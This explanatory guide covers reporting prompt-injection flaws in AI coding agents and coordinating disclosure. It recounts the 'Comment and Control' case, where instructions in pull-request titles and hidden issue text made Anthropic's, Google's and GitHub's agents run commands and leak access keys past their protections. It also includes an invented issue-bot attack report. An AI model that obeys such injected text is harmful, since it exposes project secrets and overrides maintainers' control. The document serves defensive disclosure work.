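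### Comment and Control

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan examined Claude Code Security Review, a GitHub action from Anthropic that checks pull requests (proposed code changes) for security flaws. The action put each pull request's title directly into its prompt, so an attacker could write a title that made the action run commands and publish the project's access keys in its review. Working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan then found the same pattern in Google's Gemini CLI Action and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot Agent.

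In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) explains that "comment and control" is a play on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct compromised machines. This attack used GitHub as the channel. The attacker wrote instructions in a pull request or an issue and collected the stolen keys from the agent's public reply. Guan also co-wrote the later study by Fendley and colleagues, which took its title from the case.

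The exact dates in the table come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a republished summary of the research.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | October 17, 2025 | October 29, 2025 | February 8, 2026 |
| Vendor's reply | Rated it Critical, but said the action was not built to resist prompt injection | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue, then reopened it |
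| Change | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Bounty | $100 on November 25, 2025 | $1,337 on January 20, 2026 | $500 on March 4, 2026 |
| CVE identifier or advisory by April 15, 2026 | None | None | None |

Guan's first report to Anthropic showed the agent running a harmless command. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal keys, and Guan demonstrated that it could. The company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and blocked a command that lists running programs, whose output had exposed the keys. Anthropic's documentation now warns that the action "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests) and recommends that a maintainer approve workflows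 for all outside contributors.

The projects using Anthropic's action were partly responsible for the flaw. GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, but some projects choose to grant them. Anthropic could still have protected those projects by giving a reviewing agent only the tools a review requires. It had not done so when Guan spoke to SecurityWeek for an update to *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. He said the attack still worked in principle, although he had not tried to bypass the fix fully.

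Google's repair was also limited. It added instructions telling the model how to behave, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools. Fendley and colleagues describe a successful attack on a version of Google's action that already marked the stranger's text as untrusted in the prompt and used software to restrict the agent to certain commands. Another warning in the prompt was therefore unlikely to fix the flaw.

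GitHub was clearly the right recipient for the Copilot report, since it developed the agent, ran it and hosted the repositories. Guan had hidden instructions in an issue, where a person reading the page would not see them, and a user then had to assign the issue to Copilot. The attack got past all three protections GitHub had built around the agent, which removed secrets from the environment in which commands ran, scanned outgoing code for keys and restricted network connections. GitHub initially disputed the finding, replying that this was a known issue, that it posed no significant security risk, and that staff had been unable to reproduce it.

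Guan responded with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had written a filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid him. As Guan quotes it, GitHub's closing message still called the exposure "a known consequence of the current runtime design" and said only that GitHub was exploring ways to restrict access further, although Black & White Path lists a fix on March 4. GitHub probably reopened the report because Guan had identified a protection that had failed, which is also what OpenClaw's maintainers look for.

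Guan published on April 15, 2026. By then none of the three companies had issued a CVE identifier or an advisory for these findings, and none answered Lyons's questions. Apart from Anthropic's documentation, most of what is known about the companies' replies comes from Guan. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version, so GitHub would keep using it even after a new release. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that vulnerability scanners will not flag a flaw that has no CVE identifier. By May, though, two projects using another Anthropic action had identifiers for related flaws in their own workflows.

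Reporting to the companies that could change the agents was the right first step, but it did not get a warning to the projects that needed one. Each project had to act on Anthropic's advice about approving outside contributors, but a project that had installed the action months earlier had little reason to reread the documentation.

### Telling several parties at once

Anthropic's repair was visible in the action's public code on November 25, 2025, 75 days before Guan reported the Copilot flaw to GitHub. Someone who noticed the blocked command could have guessed why it was blocked and tried a similar attack on other companies' agents. No such attempt appears in any of the accounts. The gap probably arose because Guan and his colleagues tested the products one after another, but it illustrates the risk that the first public repair will reveal a flaw that other products still have.

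A reporter who suspects that products share a weakness should find out, as far as practical, which ones have it before the first vendor releases a fix. The reporter should normally tell the developers of a shared component before the projects that use it, because the developers can prepare a fixed version for those projects to install. But if the projects can protect themselves immediately, for instance by revoking a key, there is a good case for telling them at the same time.

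Telling every project privately soon becomes impossible. Isbarov and colleagues report that in September 2026 GitHub's code search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Fendley and colleagues found 4,174 hijackable workflows across 15 widely used actions. They reported the flaws to the actions' maintainers and, where applicable, to the owners of affected workflows, and gave everyone 45 days before publication. By the time of the paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven mitigations or fixes. They withheld the attack text for unresolved cases.

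Wang and colleagues focused on 187 previously unknown flaws in projects that showed signs of use. For 102 of these, the repository had no private channel for reports, so the researchers withheld the technical details and asked the maintainers to create one. They formally reported the other 85. They received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. Someone else had already reported another 153 of the flaws they confirmed, but nobody had fixed them. Many maintainers never answer, which makes a repair in the shared component more valuable.

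All the parties should work towards the same publication date, and each should know that others are involved. Otherwise a company may publish its fix early without realising that it is exposing someone else. The drawback of a shared date is that the slowest company will want to postpone it, and users of the other products will have to wait. The reporter can reduce later arguments by saying at the start what would justify changing the date, such as evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

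When hosted services and open-source projects have the same weakness, it makes sense for the hosted services to repair theirs first and for the open-source projects to release their fixes together on the agreed date, with instructions for users. GitHub can change Copilot on its own servers without publishing the new code, so an early repair there reveals relatively little. A change to an open-source action is public immediately, and its users may take weeks to install it.

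### What a coordinator does

A reporter who cannot manage all this can ask a coordinator to pass the report to the affected parties and arrange the timing. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, does this for software flaws in general. Reporters, vendors and CERT/CC staff can work on a case together on its VINCE platform. For AI flaws, CERT/CC works with the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team. Their staff review a report and, if they think it warrants further action, arrange disclosure with developers, vendors and companies that have built the technology into their products.

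Lauren McIlvenny, the institute's technical director of threat analysis, sees CERT/CC's main advantage as its ability to check whether other vendors share a flaw. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that a person reporting a flaw in one model or system is not doing this. CERT/CC can then issue CVE identifiers and public notes about the flaw. In the Comment and Control case, a coordinator could have contacted Google and GitHub while Anthropic was still working on its fix. It could also have published a notice even if none of the three companies did, though it could not have made them remove the agents' excess tools.

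The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, and the conditions an attacker needs. A reporter may use a pseudonym. Unless told otherwise, the centre shares the reporter's contact details with vendors and credits the reporter in anything it publishes, so a reporter who wants to stay anonymous should say so on the form. The form also has a private comment box, which the centre does not share with vendors. That box would be a sensible place to list other companies that might be affected.

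Reporters in the United States may also want help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors CERT/CC's form. CISA scheduled a separate platform, VINCE-NT, to launch on September 17, 2026, with all reports to the agency required to go through it after November 17. Reporters can still contact CERT/CC through the older VINCE portal, but it is no longer the right place for someone who expects CISA to act. According to CPO Magazine, CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands have also advised companies on using government teams and other intermediaries to supplement or replace their own reporting programmes.

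### A standard report for every affected provider

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that people who find flaws in AI systems write them up in a standard form, and that the report go to every provider whose system might be affected. The idea came out of a 2024 workshop on the evaluation of AI by outsiders. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants called for standard reports, disclosure programmes for AI flaws and better infrastructure for sharing what people find. The argument for sending reports widely is that dozens of products may use the same model, and a person who reports a flaw to one company has no way to know what the other products are.

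One difficulty with the proposal is that a weakness in one product may not exist in another that uses the same model, because the second may give the model different tools. Another is that attacks may have to be adapted to each product. Fendley and colleagues' program had to fit its attack to the prompt and permissions of each workflow, so a recipient who only pasted in someone else's attack text could easily conclude wrongly that its own product was safe. A standard form can help if it describes the path from the stranger's text to the harm, but each recipient will still have to test its own software.

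Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. As an illustration, if each of 20 companies independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. This suggests sending the full details to companies that can make a repair and a general warning to everyone else. Rival companies may also be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses to one another, but they already look for flaws in one another's products. Microsoft's threat researchers, for example, discovered that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose workflow secrets.

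The most serious objection to a form that sends each report to many companies may be the volume of reports. GitHub already limits daily reports, and with such a form every recipient would have to check the same bad ones. The work grows if "flaw" includes biased answers and other faults that companies do not treat as security matters, because recipients can confirm these only by repeated tests. Someone has to filter the reports before they go to many companies, which is an argument for involving a coordinator.

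Part of the system now exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source platform built by researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. Anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw or incident, and the platform produces a standard report that software can read. The user can send it to AI developers, model-hosting platforms, government agencies, incident databases or the Software Engineering Institute. Reports sent to the institute enter VINCE, where staff decide whether to contact other vendors. McIlvenny, who also co-wrote the paper that followed the workshop, advised the project along with a colleague at the institute.

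FLARE-AI is more selective than the original proposal, because the user or a coordinator chooses the recipients instead of the report going automatically to every affected provider. That seems sensible given the risk of leaks and the number of poor reports, but it can leave that choice to the reporter. Before sending a report of an unrepaired flaw to an incident database, for example, the reporter should check whether the database publishes what it receives. Carnegie Mellon University's account describes how the route works but gives no example of a flaw repaired through it, so there is little basis yet for judging whether it reaches companies that direct reports would have missed.

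## What a report must show, and how to test without doing harm

Whoever receives a report has to reproduce the flaw before fixing it. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this process at curl, a program and code library that Stenberg founded for transferring data over the internet. The security team, then seven maintainers, quickly closed the many reports that identified no security problem. When a report seemed to have merit, they ran the reporter's demonstration and asked questions. They then worked out with the reporter what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to, agreed on a severity and wrote a first patch.

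A version number and a short demonstration may be enough to report an ordinary coding flaw. Maintainers need more information about a prompt injection, because it also depends on the model, on what the software lets the model do, and partly on chance.

### What maintainers need to know

| The report should give | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the software, and the path through the code from the stranger's text to the action | Maintainers can check whether the current code has the flaw and see where to repair it |
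| The model's name and dated version | Another model may respond differently to the same text |
| The settings, the tools and the permissions of each access key | An injected instruction can do only what these allow |
| The boundary that the attack crossed | This often decides whether the flaw is in scope |
| The harm that the reporter saw happen | Maintainers use it to set the severity |
| The number of trials and of successes | Maintainers know how often to try before they conclude that the attack fails |

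Permissions are easy to forget in a report, but they affect how much harm an injection can do. The same injected sentence that can only tamper with issues in one project could damage the code in another if that project's key can change files.

A report should state the boundary in its own sentence, because a maintainer with a rule like OpenClaw's will look for the protection that failed. For the issue bot, the reporter can write that only maintainers may close other people's issues, and that a stranger used the bot to close them.

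Reporters should also separate what they saw from what they infer, because a maintainer who catches one exaggeration will start to doubt the rest of the report. If the bot closed issues in a test, and its key would also have let it change files, the report should present the closed issues as a result and the ability to change files as a reasonable guess.

All this can fit on a page. Stenberg complained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports written with AI now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. In a good one, he wrote, a person briefly explains the problem in the first paragraph, before the full report. The reporter also has to understand the report. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that many reporters can no longer answer maintainers'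 follow-up questions.

### A report on the issue bot

The following report is about the invented bot, and its names and numbers are also invented. It leaves out the text of the test issue, which a real private report would attach because the maintainers need it to repeat the attack.

> Title: A stranger's issue can make the labelling bot close other people's issues
>
> Summary: Anyone who can open an issue can make the bot close every other open issue. The bot sends the issue's text to a model, and the connector carries out whatever action the model outputs.
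>
> Version: 1.4.2, with the default configuration file. The main branch had the same code on November 20, 2026.
>
> Path: The function build_prompt joins the title and body to the maintainers' instructions. The function run_action passes the model's answer to the connector without checking which action it contains.
>
> Model: example-model, version of October 15, 2026, with the provider's default settings.
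>
> Permissions: The test key could edit issues and change files, as the project's installation guide recommends.
>
> Boundary: Only maintainers may close another person's issue. The account that opened the test issue could read the repository but not edit it.
>
> Harm shown: The bot closed all ten of the other open issues. The key would also have allowed changes to files, but the tester did not test this.
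>
> Trials: The tester ran 50 trials on November 21, all with the same text. The bot closed all ten issues in 40 trials, some of them in 3 and none in 7. In 20 more trials without the injected instruction, it closed nothing.
>
> Where tested: A private copy, with the tester's own keys and invented issues.
>
> Suggested repair: Let the connector attach one label from a fixed list and refuse every other action. Recommend a key that cannot change files.

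The 20 trials without the instruction are a control. They suggest that the bot doesn't close issues unprompted, by mistaking them for duplicates, for instance. The three partial results count as failures because the tester had decided beforehand that success meant all ten. Counting them as successes would make the report look slightly stronger but give the maintainers less reason to trust it.

The suggested repair puts the main restriction in the connector because a narrower key isn't enough. GitHub's permission to edit issues covers both labelling and closing them, so any key that lets the bot add labels also lets it close issues.

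### When the attack works only sometimes

A success rate from a few trials is only an estimate. One common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. Let *p* be the attack's true success rate, *n* the number of trials and *s* the share that succeeded. If the trials are independent, *s* varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard deviations, the distance that covers about 95% of results. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

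(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Fourteen successes in 20 trials is a rate of 70%, but the confidence interval reaches down to 48%, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is above OpenAI's 50% threshold. Forty in 50 does, partly because the rate is higher and partly because there are more trials. Thirty-five in 50 is also 70%, and its interval lies entirely above 50%. So does the interval for 15 in 20, just one more success than 14, which is a good reason not to treat the edge of the interval as a sharp cutoff. OpenAI's staff may well accept 14 in 20 at face value, but they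 will also run their own trials, and those are less likely to contradict a reporter who has run 50.

The last two rows are for maintainers who try the attack and see it fail. An attack that works four times in ten can still fail five times in a row, so "could not reproduce" after five attempts is weak evidence. The attack in the model report would fail on the first attempt about one time in five. The reporter can keep the maintainer from closing the report too early by stating how many attempts to make.

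A tester who tries ten phrasings 20 times each and reports the best one will tend to overstate that phrasing's success rate. Even if every phrasing really worked half the time, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would succeed 15 or more times. The tester should instead choose a phrasing first, then run a fresh set of trials with it and count them all. The software should also be reset between trials, because they aren't independent if the agent remembers earlier attempts.

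It often helps to test the two halves of the attack separately. The model's half depends on chance, but the connector's half does not, and the tester can check it without a model by sending the connector a written request to close an issue. If the connector complies every time, the maintainers have a defect they can reproduce at the first attempt, along with an estimate, from the tests of the model, of how often a stranger can trigger it. The same check is useful after the repair. After twenty failed injections, the success rate could still be as high as 16%, but if the connector refuses the written request, that path is blocked whatever the model does.

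A model update can change an attack's success rate. Providers often let developers request a model by a general name that points to the newest version, so two people who use the same name a month apart may be testing different models. The reporter should record the date of the trials and, if the provider supplies one, the model's dated version. Suppose the bot's provider releases an update and the same text now succeeds in 12 trials of 50. The new interval is 14% to 37%, well below the old one, and the attack no longer meets OpenAI's threshold. But the path through the software has not changed, and at a rate of 24%, an attacker who opens 20 issues still has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The reporter should send the new figure to the maintainers without withdrawing the report.

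### Testing on a private copy

Fifty trials on the project's live bot would have been 50 attacks on the project. GitHub would also have shown the injected text to anyone who opened the issue page, and emailed it to many of the people who follow the repository. A single "harmless" trial has the same drawback, and the tester cannot be sure that it is harmless, because other automation may react to the same issue. A careful tester would proceed roughly as follows:

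1. Create a new private repository and copy the project's code and workflow files into it. GitHub's fork button is unsuitable, because a fork of a public repository is itself public.
2. Use the version and settings of the live project, as far as its public files reveal them.
3. Create access keys that work only on the test repository, and pay for the model through one's own account.
4. Fill the repository with invented issues. If the question is whether the agent leaks secrets, plant a made-up key for it to find.
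5. Ask a colleague to play the stranger, with permission to read the repository and nothing more.
6. Cut off whatever the agent does not need, such as its access to email or to the rest of the internet.
7. Write down what will count as success, run the trials, and revoke the keys afterwards.

The test copy has to stay private until the maintainers have dealt with the flaw. A researcher tested an attack on the coding agent Cline in a public copy of the project, and somebody else found the attack there and used it against the real project.

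A private copy will not match the live project exactly, because outsiders cannot see which permissions the project's keys have, and some settings never appear in its files. In the model report, the tester followed the installation guide and said so, which lets the maintainers check whether their own key is set up the same way. If the severity depends on a setting that only the maintainers can see, it is better to ask them than to attack the live project to find out.

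Guan first showed Anthropic a harmless command and demonstrated the theft of keys only on request, which seems the right order in general. The smallest action that proves the boundary failed is enough for a first report, and the maintainers can ask for more. Using a planted key makes even the larger demonstration safe, because nobody loses anything when it leaks.

Testers can't run their own copy of a hosted product such as GitHub Copilot or an email assistant, so they have to test it on the company's servers. They can still control whose data is at risk. To test an email assistant, they can send the malicious message between two mailboxes that they own and that contain only invented mail. If a stranger's data appears anyway, they should stop, keep no more of it than the report needs, and tell the company at once.

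### What policies and laws protect

Testing a private copy with one's own keys carries little risk under computer crime laws, which mostly concern access to other people's machines. The model provider's terms of use still apply to the prompts, and the provider can suspend an account that sends what look like attacks.

Hosted products are harder to test without legal risk. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contains no exception for research. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort a system's owner does not qualify. The policy does not bind state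 prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it is easier to withdraw than a law.

It also refers to security flaws, which suits some AI research better than the rest. An injection that makes an assistant forward someone's mail is a security flaw by most definitions, but a tester who gets a chatbot to produce biased or dangerous answers has a weaker claim to have found one. US copyright law has the same gap. It forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, with a temporary exemption for good-faith security research. When the Librarian of Congress renewed that exemption in October 2024, researchers had also asked for one covering the study of bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in AI. The Librarian refused because, in the Librarian's view, the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from that law would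 not have removed the account bans and terms of use that were hindering the researchers.

Companies can remove those obstacles themselves by publishing a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI providers for such promises in the paper that proposed standard flaw reports. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting programmes for companies and open-source projects, published a safe harbour written for AI research. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise covers only systems that the organisation controls. An agent may read a page on one company's site, send it to a second company's model and act through a third company's service, so one company's promise may cover only part of the test.

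Some countries protect security researchers by law. In December 2025 Portugal exempted them from punishment if, among other conditions, they act only to find and report flaws, go no further than necessary, and promptly inform the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 had no such defence at that point, although the government had said it was considering one. A tester in one country who probes a server in another may have to comply with both countries' laws.

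In practice, people who test hosted AI products in late 2026 depend mostly on the company's written permission. They should read its policy before testing, save a copy, and ask the company about any kind of test the policy doesn't mention. Piao and colleagues found that most vendors' policies still don't mention AI, so many testers will have to ask.

### What happened at curl

Maintainers have become harder to convince, and curl's records are the best evidence of why. The project has published unusually full accounts of the reports it receives, although it is not an LLM pipeline and its flaws are ordinary coding errors. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that there may be 30 billion copies of curl in use, in everything from phones to kitchen equipment. Its maintainers therefore must not miss a real flaw.

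In May 2025 someone sent the curl project a report of a new attack on its code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function it identified as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was made up. Such details used to indicate that a reporter had done some work, but they could now be produced with little effort. Stenberg told the story in a talk that Brockmeier covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), and said that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

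From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty that led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. More than 15% of submissions used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. The maintainers ended the programme on January 31, 2026, hoping that fewer people would invent flaws if nobody paid for them. They had already tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but according to Brockmeier, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

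It is hard to say how much ending the bounty helped. Money alone cannot explain curl's trouble, because other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise in reports, according to HackerOne's figures. Stenberg noted that submissions dropped at first, but from about March 2026 large numbers arrived again without any reward, and this time most were competent. By May the team was receiving more than one a day on average, about twice the rate of 2025. In one 24-hour period that month it received 18, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026.

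The table covers the project from before the slump to November. Its weekly figures come from the April 11, October 24 and November 21, 2026 issues of the same newsletter.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Not stated | More than 15% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week around September | Less than 5% |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| About a week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 awaiting publication on October 24, including some from earlier reports |
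| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| One week in November 2026 | 8 | 0 |

On October 14, in the busiest month described, the project released version 8.23.0 and published 24 vulnerabilities with it (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, October 16, 2026). The maintainers rated one of them High, the first since October 2023, and brought the release forward because of it (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Anthropic had found that flaw, according to *Daniel's week* of November 14, 2026. By then invented reports had practically disappeared, and all of the hundreds of reports received in the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent. Stenberg argued that people who urge the team to ignore such reports are asking it to leave real flaws in place.

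Later that month, because of the volume of reports, curl changed its process again. From October 26 it asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues, and kept only the worst ones private. Stenberg noted in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the maintainers had rated more than 90% of submissions in recent years below High. He hoped that outsiders would help assess these flaws, though he did not expect the total work to decrease.

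### Why a working demonstration is no longer enough

Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to curl in one batch were ordinary bugs. After the High finding, curl joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counted 5 that the maintainers confirmed, 36 that were ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs, and 1 that was completely wrong. The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

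Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The other 36 (80%) were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is due to the maintainers having recently raised their bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg wrote that 11% was below the average confirmation rate for 2026, so that average must have been more than double the worst figure for 2025.

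Many of the ordinary bugs need combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The demonstrations still run, and producing one now takes "just a prompt or two", in Stenberg's words. A demonstration used to prove that the behaviour was real and that a person had cared enough to spend days on it. Now it proves only that the behaviour is real, and maintainers have to decide by themselves whether it lets anyone do harm. In his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says this takes hours to days for each issue, and longer for better reports, while the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. He also cites an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

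A screenshot of a model following a stranger's instructions is like a demonstration that merely runs. It is easy to make, and the maintainers still have to work out whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The parts of the example report that required judgement were those on the boundary, the permissions and the harm. AI tools are still poor at this kind of judgement. Stenberg wrote that they often misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability, though he added that human reporters do too.

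Projects other than curl are also under pressure. Alpha-Omega cites a count of 88,601 CVE records published in 2026 up to October 29, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE identifiers for many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from September 17 to October 6 so its volunteers could rest, according to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026). It still published 34 identifiers in September before the pause, a monthly record.

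### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft judged AI findings before maintainers saw them. The companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most about one report for every 20 findings.

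The scanner, codenamed MDASH, filters some of its own findings. It has more than 100 specialised agents, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). One kind looks for suspicious code, another tries to refute those findings, and the system gives more weight to the ones that survive. After the scan, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific remedy, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. The manual checks took about two days per project on average.

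The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Two of them are used in LLM pipelines. AutoGPT is a platform for building agents, and developers use FastMCP to connect tools to models. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for editing images, said that it normally takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that pace, reading 2,000 raw findings would have taken at least 1,000 hours. The maintainer added that reports with a checked recommendation were much faster to handle. One of Netty's maintainers said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. Of the 55 fixes, 14 had been released, which fits that remark, although some projects may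 have been waiting for their next scheduled release.

The 55 fixes are encouraging, but all six projects came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, so they may have had more capacity than most. No similar group of projects received unchecked findings for comparison. The published figures also do not show how many of the other 44 reports maintainers rejected and how many they had not yet reached. Anthropic says of its own disclosures that maintainers sometimes misjudge whether a finding is genuine, so the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though it lags because patches take a long time to write.

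The same laboratory got a similar result on a much harder target, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the researchers used the scanner on the kernel and sent 59 reports, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE identifiers. For eight flaws, they demonstrated attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, which left little doubt that those flaws could cause harm.

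Not every project wants findings checked first. Anthropic sends some to maintainers without an independent check, in certain cases because the maintainers asked for that. A well-staffed team may prefer to see everything early and do its own sorting. Curl accepted its 45 findings unchecked, and after counting them Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial. On December 5 he wrote in *Daniel's week* that the same scanner had produced another 25, all rated low. The team put them aside until after its next release.

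A person with one finding about one bot doesn't need seven researchers to follow the steps that made the pilot's reports useful. Anyone who has already built a private copy can search the project's issues and advisories for the same flaw, repeat the attack by hand, and work out a remedy specific enough for the maintainers to try.

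## Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed, and what to do when nobody answers

A private report usually starts an embargo. The reporter and the maintainers know how to attack the software, and the people who use it do not. Withholding a warning from people in danger needs a justification, and the usual one is that secrecy protects them better than the warning would. The argument has four premises:

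1. Attackers do not yet know about the flaw.
2. A fix is coming.
3. Users will be able to apply it.
4. The secret will hold until then.

If any of these assumptions is false, an embargo may only leave users unknowingly exposed for longer. How well they hold depends largely on whether a company runs the software for its customers or people install it themselves.

### Hosted services and installed software

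Anyone can run an AI scanner over an open-source project's code, so several people may already have found a coding error there. Outsiders usually can't scan a hosted assistant's code, which makes its coding errors harder to find, but they can still try prompt injections from an ordinary account. Attackers are also more likely to know about prompt injection flaws because the technique is public. An attacker who knows that issue bots can be hijacked only has to find a project with careless settings, and can search the workflow files in public repositories to do so. An embargo on such a flaw can hide little more than the fact that a particular project is vulnerable.

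Even a rich company may take a long time to fix a flaw. At a Microsoft meeting in May 2026, a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up with an Anthropic model, according to a ProPublica article that Techdirt republished. In April alone the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint. Volunteer projects have fewer people to do the work. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, dealt with over 40 security reports in one month, after about 20 in the project's first ten years, according to a comment quoted in Willison's link post *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. Some prompt injections have no complete fix, so an embargo that waited for one would never end. The maintainers and the reporter can instead wait for a restriction on what the model may do.

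Once a company fixes a hosted service, every customer has the fix. The work of updating installed software varies much more. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing program Samba, knows engineers who seem to spend all their working time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running data centres, while their own workstations update curl automatically. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) concluded that such different projects might not all need the same security process. Sometimes users cannot install a fix because developers have made it in a project's main code but not in a released version. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces research on these "backport gaps", which used to be hard to find but are now very easy to find, including for attackers.

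Secrets also leak, partly because many people often have to see an open-source fix before it is released, so that companies that package the software can prepare their own updates. In November 2026 the security firm Semgrep got advance notice of a serious flaw, and other companies published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026), a furious post by a Semgrep employee, blames marketing departments. Other leaks are accidental. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists one among the incidents of a single week in October, when somebody posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

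The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for a hosted service whose owner responds to reports, and weakest for a popular open-source program that many people are scanning and many companies redistribute.

### How long an embargo lasts

A deadline is insurance against the possibility that no fix is coming. Ninety days is the best-known limit, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, did much to make it so. The limits in use in 2026 range from a week to three months:

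| Who applies it | Limit | When the count starts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStack's vulnerability team | 90 days at most | Not specified in its coordinator's account |
| Fendley and colleagues, for hijackable workflows | 45 days | When they told the maintainers |
| linux-distros, a private mailing list for companies and projects that package Linux | 14 days at most | The first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists |
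| The Linux kernel's security team | 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | When a robust fix is ready and its release begins |

The 90-day figure comes from the thread Bagnall wrote in. Dahlman (2026) cited the 14-day limit for linux-distros in the same thread. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporters, lists the kernel's limits.

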